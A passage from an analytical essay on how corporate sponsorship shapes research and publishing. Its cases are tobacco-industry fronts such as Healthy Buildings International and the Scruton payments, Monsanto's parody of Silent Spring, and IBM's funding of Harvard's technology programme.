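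These figures do not show that the funded authors were wrong, or that they would have written less without the money. The researchers had to judge each article's stance, and may sometimes have known who funded it. Stance also varied with country as well as with funding. Support was much more common in articles from the United Kingdom (65%) than in those from the United States (35%).

### Which questions companies fund

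A 2018 University of Sydney review by Fabbri and colleagues covered 36 studies of how companies influence the questions researchers ask. In 19 of them, companies tended to favour research on products they could sell. Medical companies funded work on drugs and devices. Food companies typically funded research on single nutrients instead of whole diets, which allowed them to market products containing those nutrients as healthy.

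Another seven studies used internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. The companies set research agendas that supported their policy positions and protected them from lawsuits. They then spread those agendas through conferences, committees and joint projects with people outside the industry.

Members of the same Sydney group also tried to trace the academic research that ten large food companies had funded. Only Coca-Cola and Mars, the chocolate maker, had disclosed enough detail. The projects they funded led to 204 publications, of which 41% dealt with physical activity and only 2% with dietary patterns. The topics suited each company's products. Physical activity featured in about 46% of the publications from Coca-Cola's projects, but in one of the 24 from Mars's. Nutrients featured in 23 of those 24, compared with about 12% of Coca-Cola's.

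The contrast between the companies is suggestive, but the study included no independent research for comparison. When the researchers did compare the topics of industry-funded and other nutrition studies, they found no statistically significant difference. However, many authors had not disclosed their funding, which could have hidden a difference.

The choice of research question can also make results look slanted. *The characteristics and extent of food industry involvement in peer-reviewed research articles* examined articles published in ten leading nutrition journals in 2018. Findings were favourable to the food industry in 56% of articles with industry involvement and 10% of a random sample without it. But the shares with unfavourable findings were similar, so articles without industry involvement were more often neither favourable nor unfavourable. Independent researchers may simply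 have studied more questions that had no bearing on a company's sales.

Scholars disagree about how much company money skews academic research in general. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out that studies on both sides have relied on surveys, interviews and individual cases, and that researchers may not notice what has influenced their choices. The evidence from internal documents doesn't depend on researchers noticing this, but it comes from companies that were trying to shape research, so it can't show how common such efforts are.

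### From trials to magazines and institutes

Sponsors can influence magazines in much the same ways as they influence science. A magazine's editor chooses topics much as a company chooses which trials to fund, and can drop an article much as a company can leave a trial unpublished. Essayists also have more room for interpretation than researchers reporting trials, whose conclusions readers can at least check against the results. This is some reason to expect sponsorship to have larger effects in magazines than in trials, though the evidence on opinion pieces is too imprecise to confirm it.

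The numbers from drug trials don't apply to magazine essays. Antidepressant trials usually measure whether a patient's symptoms fall by half, and researchers can register that outcome in advance. An essay has no registered outcome, so its author can settle on an argument at any point. Two magazines also rarely commission the same essay, so there is no fixed comparison like Effexor against Prozac. And no register lists the pieces that writers abandoned or editors turned down. If a company magazine has published nothing about a danger of the company's own product, readers can't tell whether its editor rejected proposals on the subject or never received any.

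A drug company wants studies to find that its drug works, but it can be unclear which conclusion would suit a technology company. The company might benefit from an essay that dismisses a risk, but also from one that warns of a risk that comes mainly from its competitors or that only its own product could reduce. Researchers who only count favourable and unfavourable essays could miss these benefits.

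Researchers could narrow some of these gaps by comparing what the same authors write for sponsored and independent magazines, which would hold the author constant as Oostrom held the drugs constant. Magazines could publish lists of the proposals they received and the articles they commissioned, including those they later dropped. Researchers can also compare the language in publications from sponsored institutes, such as the university energy centres that fossil fuel companies fund, with the language in publications from independent institutes.

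Kennedy and Bero (1999) studied 272 newspaper and magazine articles about research on passive smoking, published between 1981 and 1994. Although evidence of harm accumulated over those years, 62% of the articles concluded that the research was controversial. Magazines that accepted tobacco advertising were more likely to draw this conclusion. This does not prove that the money affected their coverage, because they may also have had different editors and readers from magazines that refused it. Only 15 of the 121 studies cited in the articles came from tobacco industry projects or publications, but more than half of the newspaper articles quoted industry representatives, compared with 12% of the magazine articles.

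## What tobacco company documents show about sponsored magazines, journals and scholars

Tobacco companies' own letters and memos often show why they paid for favourable articles, a motive that counting the articles would not reveal. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* explains how these documents became public. Whistle-blowers circulated some in the mid-1990s, and the companies' 1998 legal settlements with Minnesota and 46 other states released millions more. Lawsuits also forced asbestos companies to hand over documents, but nothing comparable exists for most industries.

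The documents show what the companies believed as well as what they planned. The American Nonsmokers' Rights Foundation quotes a 2006 ruling in which a US federal court found that the companies had "publicly denied what they internally acknowledged", namely that secondhand smoke is hazardous to nonsmokers.

### How researchers search the papers

The University of California, San Francisco, keeps more than 14 million of these documents in a searchable online archive. Researchers usually begin with a broad term, note the names and project titles that turn up, and then search for those. Muggli, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *"Efforts to Reprioritise the Agenda" in China*, used this method to study British American Tobacco. They searched first for words such as "China" and "hepatitis", then for the names of projects and employees. They also read papers at a depository in Guildford, England, and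 checked their findings against newspapers, laws and academic journals.

They found that from 1997 British American Tobacco funded the Beijing Liver Foundation, which ran exhibitions, broadcasts and a telephone advice line about liver disease. A 1999 company report lists one purpose as "to divert the public attention from smoking and health issues to liver diseases". This would have been almost impossible to discover without the archive, because hepatitis was very common in China and an outsider would have seen ordinary corporate charity. The foundation's website also carried studies that played down the risks of secondhand smoke.

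This way of searching is biased, because a researcher who follows the names of suspected allies will learn a lot about them and very little about grants that had no hidden purpose. The archive also has gaps. Muggli and colleagues had limited access to papers from British American Tobacco's Chinese subsidiary, because it was not a defendant in the lawsuits, and the company's released records stopped before 2002. Bero describes lawyers at Brown & Williamson, an American cigarette company, who screened scientific reports to keep them from people suing the company. Some of the most damaging papers may therefore be missing.

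Many of the surviving memos come from employees and consultants who wanted their budgets renewed, which gave them a reason to exaggerate their success. The documents are much better evidence of what a company wanted than of what it achieved.

### Healthy Buildings International

By the early 1980s, people had good reason to worry about the air in modern offices. In a 1981 essay, ISI, an information company in Philadelphia, described a building sealed so tightly that indoor pollutants had reached toxic levels. As a precaution, ISI had given each floor of its new headquarters a separate air system. The term "sick building syndrome" came into use a few years later for the illnesses such buildings caused.

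Gray Robertson, a British-born chemist, ran a small American firm that inspected and cleaned ventilation systems. The firm had only two technical employees when it began working with the tobacco industry in 1985, according to a 1994 congressional staff report reproduced in part in SourceWatch's *Healthy Buildings International*. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, paid a public relations company to arrange media tours for Robertson, who visited more than a dozen cities in 1987 alone. He renamed the firm Healthy Buildings International (HBI) in 1989. *People* magazine called him "the building doctor".

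Robertson told audiences that tobacco smoke was an overrated problem. He said the main culprits were closed air ducts and filthy filters, and that a whiff of smoke could even be a useful warning that the ventilation was not working. His account had all the parts of a frame as Entman defines it. The problem was bad air in general, the cause was poor maintenance, the people at fault were those who ran the building, and the remedy was ventilation. Because this account treated smoke as a symptom, a smoking ban would seem to leave the cause unaddressed.

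HBI also published a glossy magazine, *Healthy Buildings International Magazine*, at an estimated cost of $500,000 to $750,000 a year, a large sum for a firm whose total sales had been $1.2 million in 1986. In some accounts, Philip Morris paid part of the cost. According to the congressional report, it covered all the magazine's expenses from September 1990 to November 1992 and also paid HBI a substantial fee. The magazine appeared in eight languages, including Finnish, and went to readers around the world.

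The evidence that Philip Morris paid for the magazine is much stronger than the evidence that it decided what the magazine printed. The Los Angeles Times' *Inspection Firm Accused of Being Smoke Screen for Tobacco Industry* reported on a lawsuit in which Jeffrey Seckler, a former HBI employee, alleged that Philip Morris controlled the content. The case ended in 1998 without a verdict. Tobacco companies funded a $100,000 settlement, and Seckler accepted that, as far as he knew, HBI had not defrauded its federal clients.

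The congressional report quotes an internal document that gives the operation's key objective as "to broaden the debate on indoor air quality to deflect the ETS challenge". ETS, or environmental tobacco smoke, was the industry's term for secondhand smoke. A 1991 Philip Morris document from Australia cited press articles and transcripts as proof of success and noted "how rarely ETS is mentioned". Someone who read only the articles could not have known that the omission was intended.

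HBI concealed who was paying for its work. Gray Robertson's brother Joe ran an Australian branch, which the industry had helped to start. The branch's charges, typically $1,000 a day, went through HBI's American office to a law firm that acted for Philip Morris, which passed them on. Joe Robertson also cleared his speaking engagements with Philip Morris. "He accepts those we agree on", one of its employees wrote. In *'Sick Building Syndrome'*, a 1987 letter to Philip Morris, Gray Robertson worried that further media tours would expose his firm's ties to the industry.

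Robertson's ties to the tobacco industry stayed out of the news until the Los Angeles Times' *Indoor Pollution Expert Echoes Tobacco Lobby View* (1992). When a reporter asked about tobacco funding, Robertson first said that he had only inspected a few buildings for tobacco companies. Shown the Tobacco Institute's documents, he replied that making appearances for people did not necessarily make him their consultant, though the Institute's spokeswoman considered him one. He also said that he gave clients the same honest findings whether they liked them or not.

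### Why the distraction was persuasive

A former tobacco industry official told the Los Angeles Times that sick buildings were probably the industry's best argument, "because it actually has some foundation to it". People outside the industry also took indoor air seriously. In 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency published an issue of its journal on indoor air, with articles on sick buildings, the economic effects of poor air and the lessons of radon. HBI's campaign is a good example of industrial distraction because the problem it publicised was real.

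The industry also paid for research on other causes. In 1988, three tobacco companies founded the Center for Indoor Air Research. According to Bero, 70% of the funded projects that its scientific advisers reviewed were about pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Tobacco executives reviewed a separate group of projects, and almost two-thirds of those were about secondhand smoke. Most of these measured people's exposure to smoke rather than its effects on their health, which could support the industry's claim that exposure was too low to matter.

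The Center paid HBI more than $200,000 to measure smoke in 585 offices. The study concluded that good ventilation could keep the air acceptable even with moderate smoking. A congressional investigation found fabricated and altered data in the study. The Justice Department later dropped its case against HBI, citing a lack of evidence.

Other manufacturers could also benefit from a focus on ventilation. Levin (1991), in *Ventilation and Problem Buildings*, accused the Business Council on Indoor Air, a trade group, of concentrating on ventilation to avoid discussing the pollutants its members made. Robertson sat on the council's board. The criticism appeared in a specialist newsletter while the campaign was under way, so experts could recognise a self-serving emphasis without seeing secret papers, though they could not prove that tobacco companies had planned it.

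### Social scientists and arguments that left health out

HBI's campaign still treated indoor air as a health problem, but another tobacco programme tried to move the discussion away from health altogether. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* describes how an international committee of tobacco companies set up a Social Acceptability Working Party in the late 1970s because smoking was becoming less acceptable in several countries. The working party warned that the industry would "run grave risks of further reverses" until society believed that smoking did not harm nearby nonsmokers.

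Tobacco companies ran the Social Costs/Social Values project from 1979 to 1989 to answer the World Health Organization's argument that smoking imposed costs on society, and to "drive a wedge" between anti-smoking campaigners and other nonsmokers. *Tobacco industry sociological programs to influence public beliefs about smoking* (Landman, Cortese and Glantz, 2008) uses industry archives to show how the project and its successor recruited sociologists, philosophers, economists and other academics, who did not fully acknowledge their relationship with the industry.

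Landman lists some of the resulting arguments: smoking has social benefits, cigarette taxes fall hardest on the poor, anti-smoking campaigners act out of self-interest, and cost-benefit analysis is the wrong way to think about smoking. An honest scholar could hold any of these views without saying anything false about cancer. But they shift the discussion from how many people smoking makes ill to who has the right to interfere and who bears the cost. Someone can join that discussion without disputing the medical evidence or even thinking about it.

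The industry also tried to shape how people received the scholars' work. It promoted their books, trained them to speak to the media, organised tours, and commissioned and placed favourable reviews. A reader who consulted a review to check whether a book was reliable might therefore have been reading one arranged by the book's sponsor. Sponsoring books was an established method by then. *From the tobacco industry's uses of science for public relations purposes* dates the first book sponsored by the tobacco industry to 1960 and notes that the industry appreciated the press coverage.

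Some of these efforts reached almost nobody directly. In May 1981, the project held a conference at the University of Pennsylvania on the costs and benefits of regulating consumer products. Six of the eight speakers were industry consultants. The organisers invited 10,000 people and 22 came. They published the proceedings as a book, which could have made the event look more substantial to later readers than it was.

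In 1988 the US Surgeon General concluded that nicotine was addictive, and the tobacco industry formed a group called Associates for Research in the Science of Enjoyment, or ARISE. Its members toured the world until about 1999 without acknowledging the industry's role. They said that smoking, drinking tea, eating chocolate and shopping all improved health by relieving stress. By grouping cigarettes with tea and chocolate, they drew attention away from addiction and presented smoking as one of many small pleasures that adults choose for themselves.

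The archives also contain objections from inside the industry. The committee that set up the Social Acceptability Working Party also had a medical research group. When the group's members learned that the committee intended to pursue only research with favourable results, they called this "unethical" and "downright stupid". The committee's board disbanded the group in September 1979.

### A journal and the people who ran it

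In the late 1980s, the tobacco industry helped set up a scholarly body, the International Society of the Built Environment, whose journal was *Indoor and Built Environment*. In *Environmental tobacco smoke research published in the journal Indoor and Built Environment* (2005), Garne, Watson and colleagues searched tobacco documents for the people who ran the society and the journal.

| What Garne and colleagues counted | Result |
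|---|---|
| Society executives with financial ties to the industry, 1992 | 6 of 6 |
| Society executives with financial ties to the industry, 2002 | 7 of 8 |
| Editorial board members with a history of such ties, 1992 | 67% |
| Editorial board members with a history of such ties, 2002 | 66% |
| Papers on secondhand smoke with conclusions that suited the industry | 40 of 66 (61%) |
| Those 40 papers with at least one author who had industry ties | 36 of 40 (90%) |

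More than half of the journal's papers on secondhand smoke (36 of 66) reached conclusions that suited the industry and had an author with a history of ties to it. Measuring the effect of funding would also require knowing how many of the 26 papers that did not suit the industry had such authors. Garne and colleagues used their own judgement to decide which conclusions suited the industry, and some of the ties they counted may have ended. They conclude only that the industry "may have been unduly influential" on the journal's content.

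The executives' financial ties ran through industry lawyers, so a reader looking for a tobacco company's name could easily have missed them. As with HBI, the risk was secondhand smoke, but here papers in a scholarly journal could make the danger look like an open scientific question, and opponents of restrictions could then cite those papers.

Bero describes eleven symposia on passive smoking whose proceedings were published between 1965 and 1993, six of them with tobacco industry sponsorship. Researchers compared 297 symposium articles with 100 randomly chosen journal articles on the same subject. The symposium articles were more likely to agree with the industry that tobacco smoke was not harmful (46% against 20%) and less likely to disclose their funding (22% against 60%). Sponsorship may not account for all of the difference, because none of the symposia used peer review and five had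 no tobacco sponsor. People still cited the articles as if they were ordinary scientific papers, including in government hearings.

### Roger Scruton and Japan Tobacco

A leaked email revealed that Japan Tobacco International was paying Roger Scruton, a conservative British philosopher who also wrote for newspapers. The email, dated October 2001 and in the name of his wife and business partner, Sophie Scruton, included a request to raise the couple's fee from £4,500 to £5,500 a month. *The Guardian* published extracts in January 2002, in a report that GMWatch (2002) reposted.

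The Scrutons said they would aim to place an article every two months in one of eight publications, including *The Times*, the *Financial Times* and *The Economist*. Roger Scruton might write one or more himself, and "we would do our best to get other journalists to join in". The extra £12,000 a year would have come to £2,000 per article. Roger Scruton also advised the company to shift attention to the health risks of other products.

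Scruton had already written about tobacco without telling his readers who was paying him. In one pamphlet, for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British think tank, he argued that the World Health Organization's planned international tobacco convention would give "massive legislative and policing powers" to "unaccountable bureaucrats". He presented officials as the danger and said little about disease. The Independent reported that he had apparently not declared his interest.

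Scruton did not deny the arrangement. The Independent's *Tales of the City* quotes him as saying that Japan Tobacco was paying mainly for "a briefing for tobacco companies about freedom", and that he was "on the payroll of lots of things". The email had called public affairs a business of "shysters and sharks". Scruton told *The Guardian* that he meant the fees other consultants demanded, and that his own firm was "a small cottage industry". He also defended himself in *The Spectator*. The Dish's *Poseur Alert* (2002) quotes his description of the firm's business card, which listed hedge-laying, musicology and "logic-chopping" along with public affairs.

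Woolf (2002) reported in *Scruton sacked by second newspaper for tobacco links* that the *Financial Times* had dropped Scruton and that *The Wall Street Journal* had told him to take "a holiday" from its pages. The *Journal* said that writers should disclose such ties "so readers can make up their own minds".

The email shows an offer and a price, but not how many articles the money led to or whether Scruton ever wrote something he did not believe. His offer to recruit other journalists matters more for the wider debate, because readers who saw several writers make similar arguments would probably have assumed that each had reached them independently.

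All these sponsors valued secrecy. British American Tobacco worked through the liver foundation because, as it wrote of China's health ministry, the company "cannot, credibly, directly communicate with the Ministry". This supports the idea that people discount a message when they know who paid for it, though it shows only what the companies expected, not how audiences behaved. The tobacco case is also a limited guide to magazines that print their owner's name on the cover, because those magazines give up the secrecy that the tobacco companies worked hardest to protect.

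### How well the campaigns worked

Landman and colleagues conclude that the two social science programmes allowed the industry to affect public and academic discussion of smoking. The documents show that the industry put books, interviews and conferences into circulation, but researchers would also need evidence about the audience to show that people's views changed. The companies often counted coverage instead. After Gray Robertson and other consultants visited Australia in 1987, for example, Philip Morris noted that the tour had produced nine stories in daily newspapers, only one of them negative.

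In the United States, the ventilation campaign had limited success. In 1988 Philip Morris hoped that ventilation companies would take up the campaign for their own profit, so that Philip Morris could stop paying for it. In 1999 its planners concluded that these companies still saw no business opportunity in accommodating smokers. Despite the tobacco industry's lobbying, the main American ventilation standard that year assumed that nobody would be smoking. Talk of sick buildings also failed to keep secondhand smoke off the government's agenda, since the Environmental Protection Agency classified it as a human carcinogen in 1992.

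The campaign pointed to a real problem but had no adequate remedy for secondhand smoke. In 1990 Philip Morris gave $1 million to a professor at Virginia Polytechnic Institute to test a new ventilation system. An industry assessment found that so much nicotine would remain in the air that smoking indoors "may not be possible". The company nevertheless praised the system in press releases in 1991. Ventilation strong enough to control the health risks would have been far too expensive, while a ban on indoor smoking was simple and cheap. Building owners could compare the two options regardless of what they had read in HBI's magazine.

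The industry did better in some other countries. An HBI employee sat on the Australian committee that was revising the national ventilation standard, and HBI gave Philip Morris confidential submissions from health groups. After years of dispute, the standard appeared in 2002 with the calculations of the risk from passive smoking in a non-binding appendix. The committee's parent body removed HBI that November, after seeing evidence of the leaks. In Britain, the government worked with the industry's allies in the hospitality trade on a Public Places Charter, which promoted ventilation and did not address the health effects of smoke. The charter became official policy in 1999 and was still policy in late 2003, although few businesses complied.

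## Company magazines and institutes on pesticides and automation in the 1960s

The tobacco companies mostly hid their role in the venues they funded, but in the 1960s two other American companies paid openly. The chemical company Monsanto used its own magazine to reply within weeks to a critic's best-selling attack on pesticides. The computer maker IBM gave Harvard University $5 million to fund years of work on how technology was changing society, by scholars IBM did not employ.

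### Monsanto's answer to *Silent Spring*

Rachel Carson was a biologist famous for her books about the sea. In June 1962 *The New Yorker* printed a condensed version of her next book, *Silent Spring*, in three issues, and the book itself came out in late September. It opens with a fable about a pretty farming town that pesticides leave lifeless and silent. Carson argued that farmers and government agencies were spraying DDT and other insecticides with little idea of the harm they did to wildlife and people.

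Monsanto's magazine published "The Desolate Year", a parody that inverted the fable in *Silent Spring* by imagining famine and disease in a world that had banned pesticides. Krupke, Prasad and Anelli (2007), in *Professional Entomology and the 44 Noisy Years since Silent Spring*, report that Monsanto distributed 5,000 copies in October 1962. Distillations' *Loud and Clear* also dates the parody to the month after the book appeared, but Environment & Society Portal's *Industrial and Agricultural Interests Fight Back* gives the year as 1963. October 1962 is almost certainly right, since two accounts agree on the month and the third gives only a year. Monsanto could respond this quickly because it owned the magazine and didn't have to persuade an outside editor.

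The parody could persuade readers even if pesticides were harmful, as long as they feared hunger and malaria more than DDT. O'Connor and Freeborn's wind power example works the same way, by drawing attention to the drawbacks of a policy that a company opposes. Monsanto also had a point, because DDT had protected soldiers and civilians from malaria and typhus during the Second World War, and Carson said little about such successes. Krupke and colleagues quote a scientific reviewer who complained of this omission in 1964. He checked 23 of Carson's more striking examples and figures and found the facts "essentially correct", though heavily selected.

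But Carson had not proposed a ban. "It is not my contention that chemical insecticides must never be used", she wrote in the book. In a speech that autumn, she quoted a newspaper's remark that her critics were busy refuting "statements that were never made". Monsanto's writers may have honestly misread her. Mart (2010), in *Rhetoric and Response*, describes two scholars' disagreement about the *New Yorker* articles. Priscilla Coit Murphy argues that a reader could have taken the articles as a call to ban all pesticides, because they left out many of the book's cautions. Gary Kroll finds them conservative, because they focused more on the danger to humans than on the balance of nature.

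### How Carson's book fared

*Silent Spring* stayed on the best-seller lists into 1963. According to the Library of America (2018), it had sold more than a million copies by the time Carson died, less than two years after publication. That is at least 200 copies for every copy of the parody that Monsanto handed out.

The parody was only one part of the industry's response. The National Agricultural Chemical Association hired a public relations firm and warned newspaper and magazine editors that favourable reviews could cost them advertising. Krupke and colleagues put the association's spending at more than $250,000, while the Environment & Society Portal puts it at $25,000, so one of the figures probably has a misplaced zero. A nutrition foundation supported by 54 chemical and food companies sent a "Fact Kit" on Carson's book to thousands of officials, university departments and doctors.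 An agricultural magazine printed its own parody. Even if public opinion had turned against Carson, nobody could have said how much "The Desolate Year" had contributed.

Historians disagree about how the press treated Rachel Carson after *Silent Spring*. Krupke and colleagues list unfavourable reviews in *Time*, *Newsweek*, *The Economist* and many newspapers, and say much of the popular press was hostile. Mart finds that most press stories were overwhelmingly positive. Both could be right if the big magazines disliked the book and local papers welcomed it, but settling the matter would require a count of the coverage.

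If Monsanto hoped to keep pesticides from becoming a public concern, it failed. President Kennedy told his Science Advisory Committee to investigate them. Before Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, American regulation dealt mainly with whether pesticides worked, but afterwards regulators also had to consider their environmental effects. The United States banned DDT in 1972. Robert Roland, who later led the chemical manufacturers' association, said the industry had been wrong not to engage properly with Carson and the issues she raised.

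The industry's sales grew even though its arguments were much less successful. Mart points out that American farms had doubled their use of pesticides by 1994, and asks why Carson's celebrated book changed so little. She argues that this was partly because Carson, her supporters, her opponents and the press all emphasised the most moderate part of the book's message. Favourable articles repeatedly described Carson as objecting only to "misuse" or "indiscriminate" use. This presented careless spraying as the problem and left out her larger challenge to the idea that people could control nature with chemicals.

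The accusation that Carson wanted a ban may have helped narrow the debate in this way, because she and her defenders had to keep denying it. One newspaper reported that she was tired of explaining "for the zillionth time" that she did not want to stop all use of pesticides. Each denial also reassured readers that pesticides would remain in use. But this account of Monsanto's influence is a guess, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Carson had stated her moderate position in the book before the parody appeared, and her agent had expected people to call her a crackpot. Farmers also had strong economic reasons to keep spraying, whatever the magazines printed.

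The Entomological Society of America, the professional body for insect scientists, surveyed the public in 1962 and 1963 and reported no statistical change in opinion about the need for insect control or the use of insecticides. This is weak evidence that Carson had failed to persuade people. Respondents still had pests and wanted them controlled, but someone newly afraid of DDT could have said the same. The society also had an interest in the result, because Carson had accused its members of depending on chemical companies.

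That accusation concerned research funding. Carson cited a 1960 report that only 2% of the country's economic entomologists, who study insects that damage crops and property, were working on biological controls, such as natural enemies of pests. Many of the others worked on chemicals, and she wrote that the chemical industry paid for the entire research programmes of some leading advocates of spraying. Krupke and colleagues note that she never published evidence that the money had changed anyone's results. Her figure is better evidence of undone science, since a shortage of work on alternatives would leave farmers with few choices even if every insecticide study were honest. It doesn't show that company money caused the shortage.

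Robert Rudd's *Pesticides and the Living Landscape* (1964) reached the same conclusions as Carson but addressed scientists. Two years later, an ecologist complained that Carson's critics had largely ignored Rudd. This rough comparison suggests that the industry was reacting more to the size of Carson's audience than to her argument, although by 1964 the argument was no longer new.

### IBM and the fear of computers

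IBM had a longer-running problem with public opinion. In 1950 a *Time* cover story about a computer asked "Can Man Build a Superman?", and a few years later *Collier's* asked readers whether a mechanical brain could replace them. *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*, a chapter from a history of computing, describes IBM's efforts from the early 1950s to convince people that computers were not about to take over.

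One of these efforts was *Desk Set* (1957), a romantic comedy with Katharine Hepburn and Spencer Tracy. IBM sponsored part of the film, supplied the equipment and trained its operators. Tracy plays an efficiency expert who brings a computer into a broadcaster's reference library, where Hepburn and her fellow librarians suspect that it will take their jobs. The computer proves useful but not very intelligent. When a technician asks it about the island of "Curfew" instead of Corfu, it malfunctions and has to be fixed with a hairpin. The film also mentions a second computer in the payroll department, where the staff had no one like Hepburn's character to defend them.

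Like later company-funded discussion of technology, *Desk Set* openly raised the public's fear and then answered it. IBM's involvement was also easy to see, since the film opens in an IBM showroom and the credits thank the company. The reassurance had some basis. According to the same chapter, computers in the 1950s and early 1960s generally did not displace large numbers of workers, except in a few occupations.

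### The Harvard Program on Technology and Society

In 1964 IBM's chairman, Thomas Watson, and Harvard's president, Nathan Pusey, announced a ten-year programme of research on the social effects of technological change and automation. Hertzberg, in *IBM Gives Harvard $5 Million Grant For Study of Effects of Automation*, lists the likely topics as how to forecast technological developments and how these affect labour, the structure of industry, skills, education and international competition. Pusey also hoped to learn which social conditions and public policies "foster scientific and technological progress", so the programme would study how to encourage technology as well as how to adjust to it.

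Harvard ran the programme. A committee of ten faculty members, led by the dean of the business school, appointed the director, Emmanuel Mesthene, who had worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the military. A separate advisory committee of 29 people would help evaluate and communicate the results. The Harvard Crimson reported that its chairman was Marvin Bower, the head of the consulting firm McKinsey, and that its members included a senator, a Supreme Court justice and executives from Xerox, Lockheed and Polaroid. Two of the country's most powerful union leaders, George Meany and Walter Reuther, also sat on the committee. They could advise on the programme's scope, but the professors made the decisions.

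The programme's report on its first year included a complaint that it was confining itself to problems that involved no conflict of values. The advisory committee did not endorse the complaint. The next annual report called mass unemployment unlikely and found no evidence that automation was steadily shrinking the workforce, which would have pleased IBM. But it also warned that very large scientific projects seemed to be leading towards more centralised control, and that electronic record-keeping threatened people's privacy, an awkward subject for a company that sold record-keeping machines.

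The Harvard Crimson's *Technology Makes Us 'Individuals'* summed up the conclusion Mesthene had reached by 1969 as "Science is good for you". His group held that technology had given most Americans more personal choice, wider experience and a stronger sense of their own worth than ever before. Edward Shils, a sociologist in the group, added that people who valued themselves more highly made more aggressive demands on governments, which increased the risk of public disorder. Mesthene expected the country to rely increasingly on technical experts, and thought citizens would have to work harder to understand what these experts were doing in order to hold them to account.

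Mesthene told the newspaper that IBM had not interfered since the programme began and had helped with research only when the group asked. He also said that Harvard had turned down IBM's original offer, a grant to study how automation affected employment, because it was too narrow. The university accepted once the subject became automation and society. This is Mesthene's own account, and he had a reputation to protect.

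If the account is accurate, IBM itself proposed studying jobs, which counts against the suspicion that it wanted to draw attention away from them. Broadening the subject may still have suited the company. A study of employment alone would have had to report whether computers were putting people out of work, and readers could have checked its answer against employment figures. It is harder to check whether Americans have a stronger sense of their own worth than people did in the eighteenth century.

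### What the critics thought was missing

The best-known attack on the programme was *Technology: The Opiate of the Intellectuals*, by John McDermott, a social scientist at the State University of New York. It appeared in *The New York Review of Books* on 31 July 1969, less than two weeks after the first moon landing, as a review of the programme's fourth annual report. McCray explains in *Technology – Still an Opiate?* that McDermott's main target was Mesthene's section on technology's role in society.

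McDermott compared Mesthene's outlook to a belief in free markets. On this view, further innovation will fix any bad side effects of innovation, so restricting it only does harm. McDermott called this creed "laissez innover", after laissez-faire. Its believers see engineers and managers as problem solvers with no interests of their own. He replied that technology was giving these people power over everyone else and widening the gap between the classes. His chief example was the Vietnam War. Computers helped to choose where to bomb by estimating the probability that enemy troops or supplies were at a given place. The soldiers fighting the war could not follow these calculations, which gave little weight to Vietnamese lives.

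McDermott's argument was strongest on what Mesthene had left out and weaker on what would happen next. In a passage reprinted in The Awl's *A Theory of Technology*, he predicts a return to class-based politics but admits that the evidence "is as yet inadequate". He also based his conclusions about the outlook of a whole group of writers largely on a single report.

A later reviewer in The New York Review of Books criticised Mesthene's own book in terms similar to the complaint from the programme's first year. The reviewer wrote that Mesthene assumed Americans already agreed on their goals, and that he saw student protest as a failure to teach young people society's values before television showed them how often adults ignored those values. In the reviewer's view, Mesthene did not consider that the protesters might have good reasons to reject the values themselves. If everyone shares the same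 goals, technology creates only problems of adjustment, and nobody needs to ask whether some people gain at the expense of others.

### Why the conclusions suited IBM

Industrial selection is one possible explanation, since a computer maker would want scholars who thought well of computers. But Harvard made the decisions, so either IBM trusted the university to choose such scholars or the professors chose them for their own reasons. A committee led by the dean of a business school might have picked a former RAND employee regardless of who was paying.

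The programme also published less favourable views. Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard computer scientist, wrote what the *Review*'s critic called a "highly critical examination" of technology in education, with a reference to "innovation-drunk schools". The programme reprinted his *Educational technology: new myths and old realities* (1969). Schools were a promising market for computers, so a sponsor who vetted everything would have had reason to block this. But one sceptic does not rule out a general bias, because a few critics can make a programme more credible without changing the conclusions its director announces.

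Mesthene may simply have been typical of his time. The *Review*'s critic compared his book with a study by Radovan Richta and colleagues at the Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences. Richta was a Marxist and had no money from IBM, yet he also treats technology as the force that drives society and "virtually ignores political movements". This is evidence that someone could have Mesthene's blind spot without IBM's funding. But Richta was not neutral either, since one of his main themes was that Czechoslovakia needed to modernise its economy through science and technology.

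The optimism of the period also can't explain everything, because many people at the time were worried about technology. *The Historical Emergence of STS as an Academic Field* (Cutcliffe, 2001) describes a wave of criticism that included Carson's book, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on car makers, and the work of Jacques Ellul and Lewis Mumford, who both wrote about technology as an overpowering system. The optimism made it easy to find someone like Mesthene, but Harvard did not have to put him in charge and could have built a programme around these critics instead.

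The programme may also have reached the right conclusions, which happened to suit IBM. This is fairly plausible for employment, since computers had not yet caused the mass unemployment that people feared. It is much harder to defend for the claims about choice and self-worth, because Mesthene compared city dwellers of the 1960s with eighteenth-century factory workers whose feelings nobody had measured.

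These explanations can all be partly true, but a mixture of the first two seems most likely: optimists were easy to find among established scholars, and the people running a programme with close links to business had little reason to look further. Nothing in the public record shows that IBM chose the people or shaped the findings.

The programme's end doesn't settle the question either. It closed in 1972, about two years early, and Cutcliffe attributes this mainly to "bureaucratic infighting". He doesn't name the parties or suggest that IBM was punishing anyone. The programme's last publication was a 285-page final review of its work (Harvard University, 1972). The university's archives may hold better evidence. SNAC's *Records of the Program on Technology and Society, 1963-1972* lists 40 containers of minutes, correspondence and other papers, some of them about relations with business. The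 records begin a year before the grant, so they may show who else Harvard considered for director and what IBM said when the university refused its first offer.

### What single cases can show

Anyone who read "The Desolate Year" in Monsanto's magazine could see whose interest it served. IBM was just as open about its grant, as AI companies are when they put their names on institutes, but Harvard professors drew the conclusions. McDermott and the other critics therefore had to argue with the ideas themselves and could not dismiss them as sales talk. The advantage of Monsanto's approach was that the company knew what its magazine would print, while IBM had no guarantee that its professors would produce anything it liked.

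Carson's success shows that a company with its own magazine and a well-funded industry behind it can still lose a public argument, and Oettinger's work shows that a company-funded programme can publish criticism of a technology its sponsor sells. Neither case can show how often such outcomes occur. The Monsanto and Harvard cases are also famous, partly because each involved a famous book or essay, and less dramatic cases may have turned out differently.

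We also cannot tell from a single case how large an effect the money had, because there is no comparable Harvard programme without IBM funding. Without the programme, Mesthene might have written the same book with a government grant, or written nothing and left the subject to its critics. The field that the programme helped to start did not adopt its cheerful tone. Cutcliffe calls the programme the first major American effort in the academic study of science, technology and society, but describes much of the field's early literature as "anti-establishment and highly critical".

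A historian could look for IBM's influence by comparing the topics and authors chosen at Harvard with those chosen at Cornell University, which started its own programme in 1969, partly in response to student unrest. But Harvard had made its plans five years earlier, before the largest protests against the Vietnam War, so any differences might be due more to timing than to IBM.

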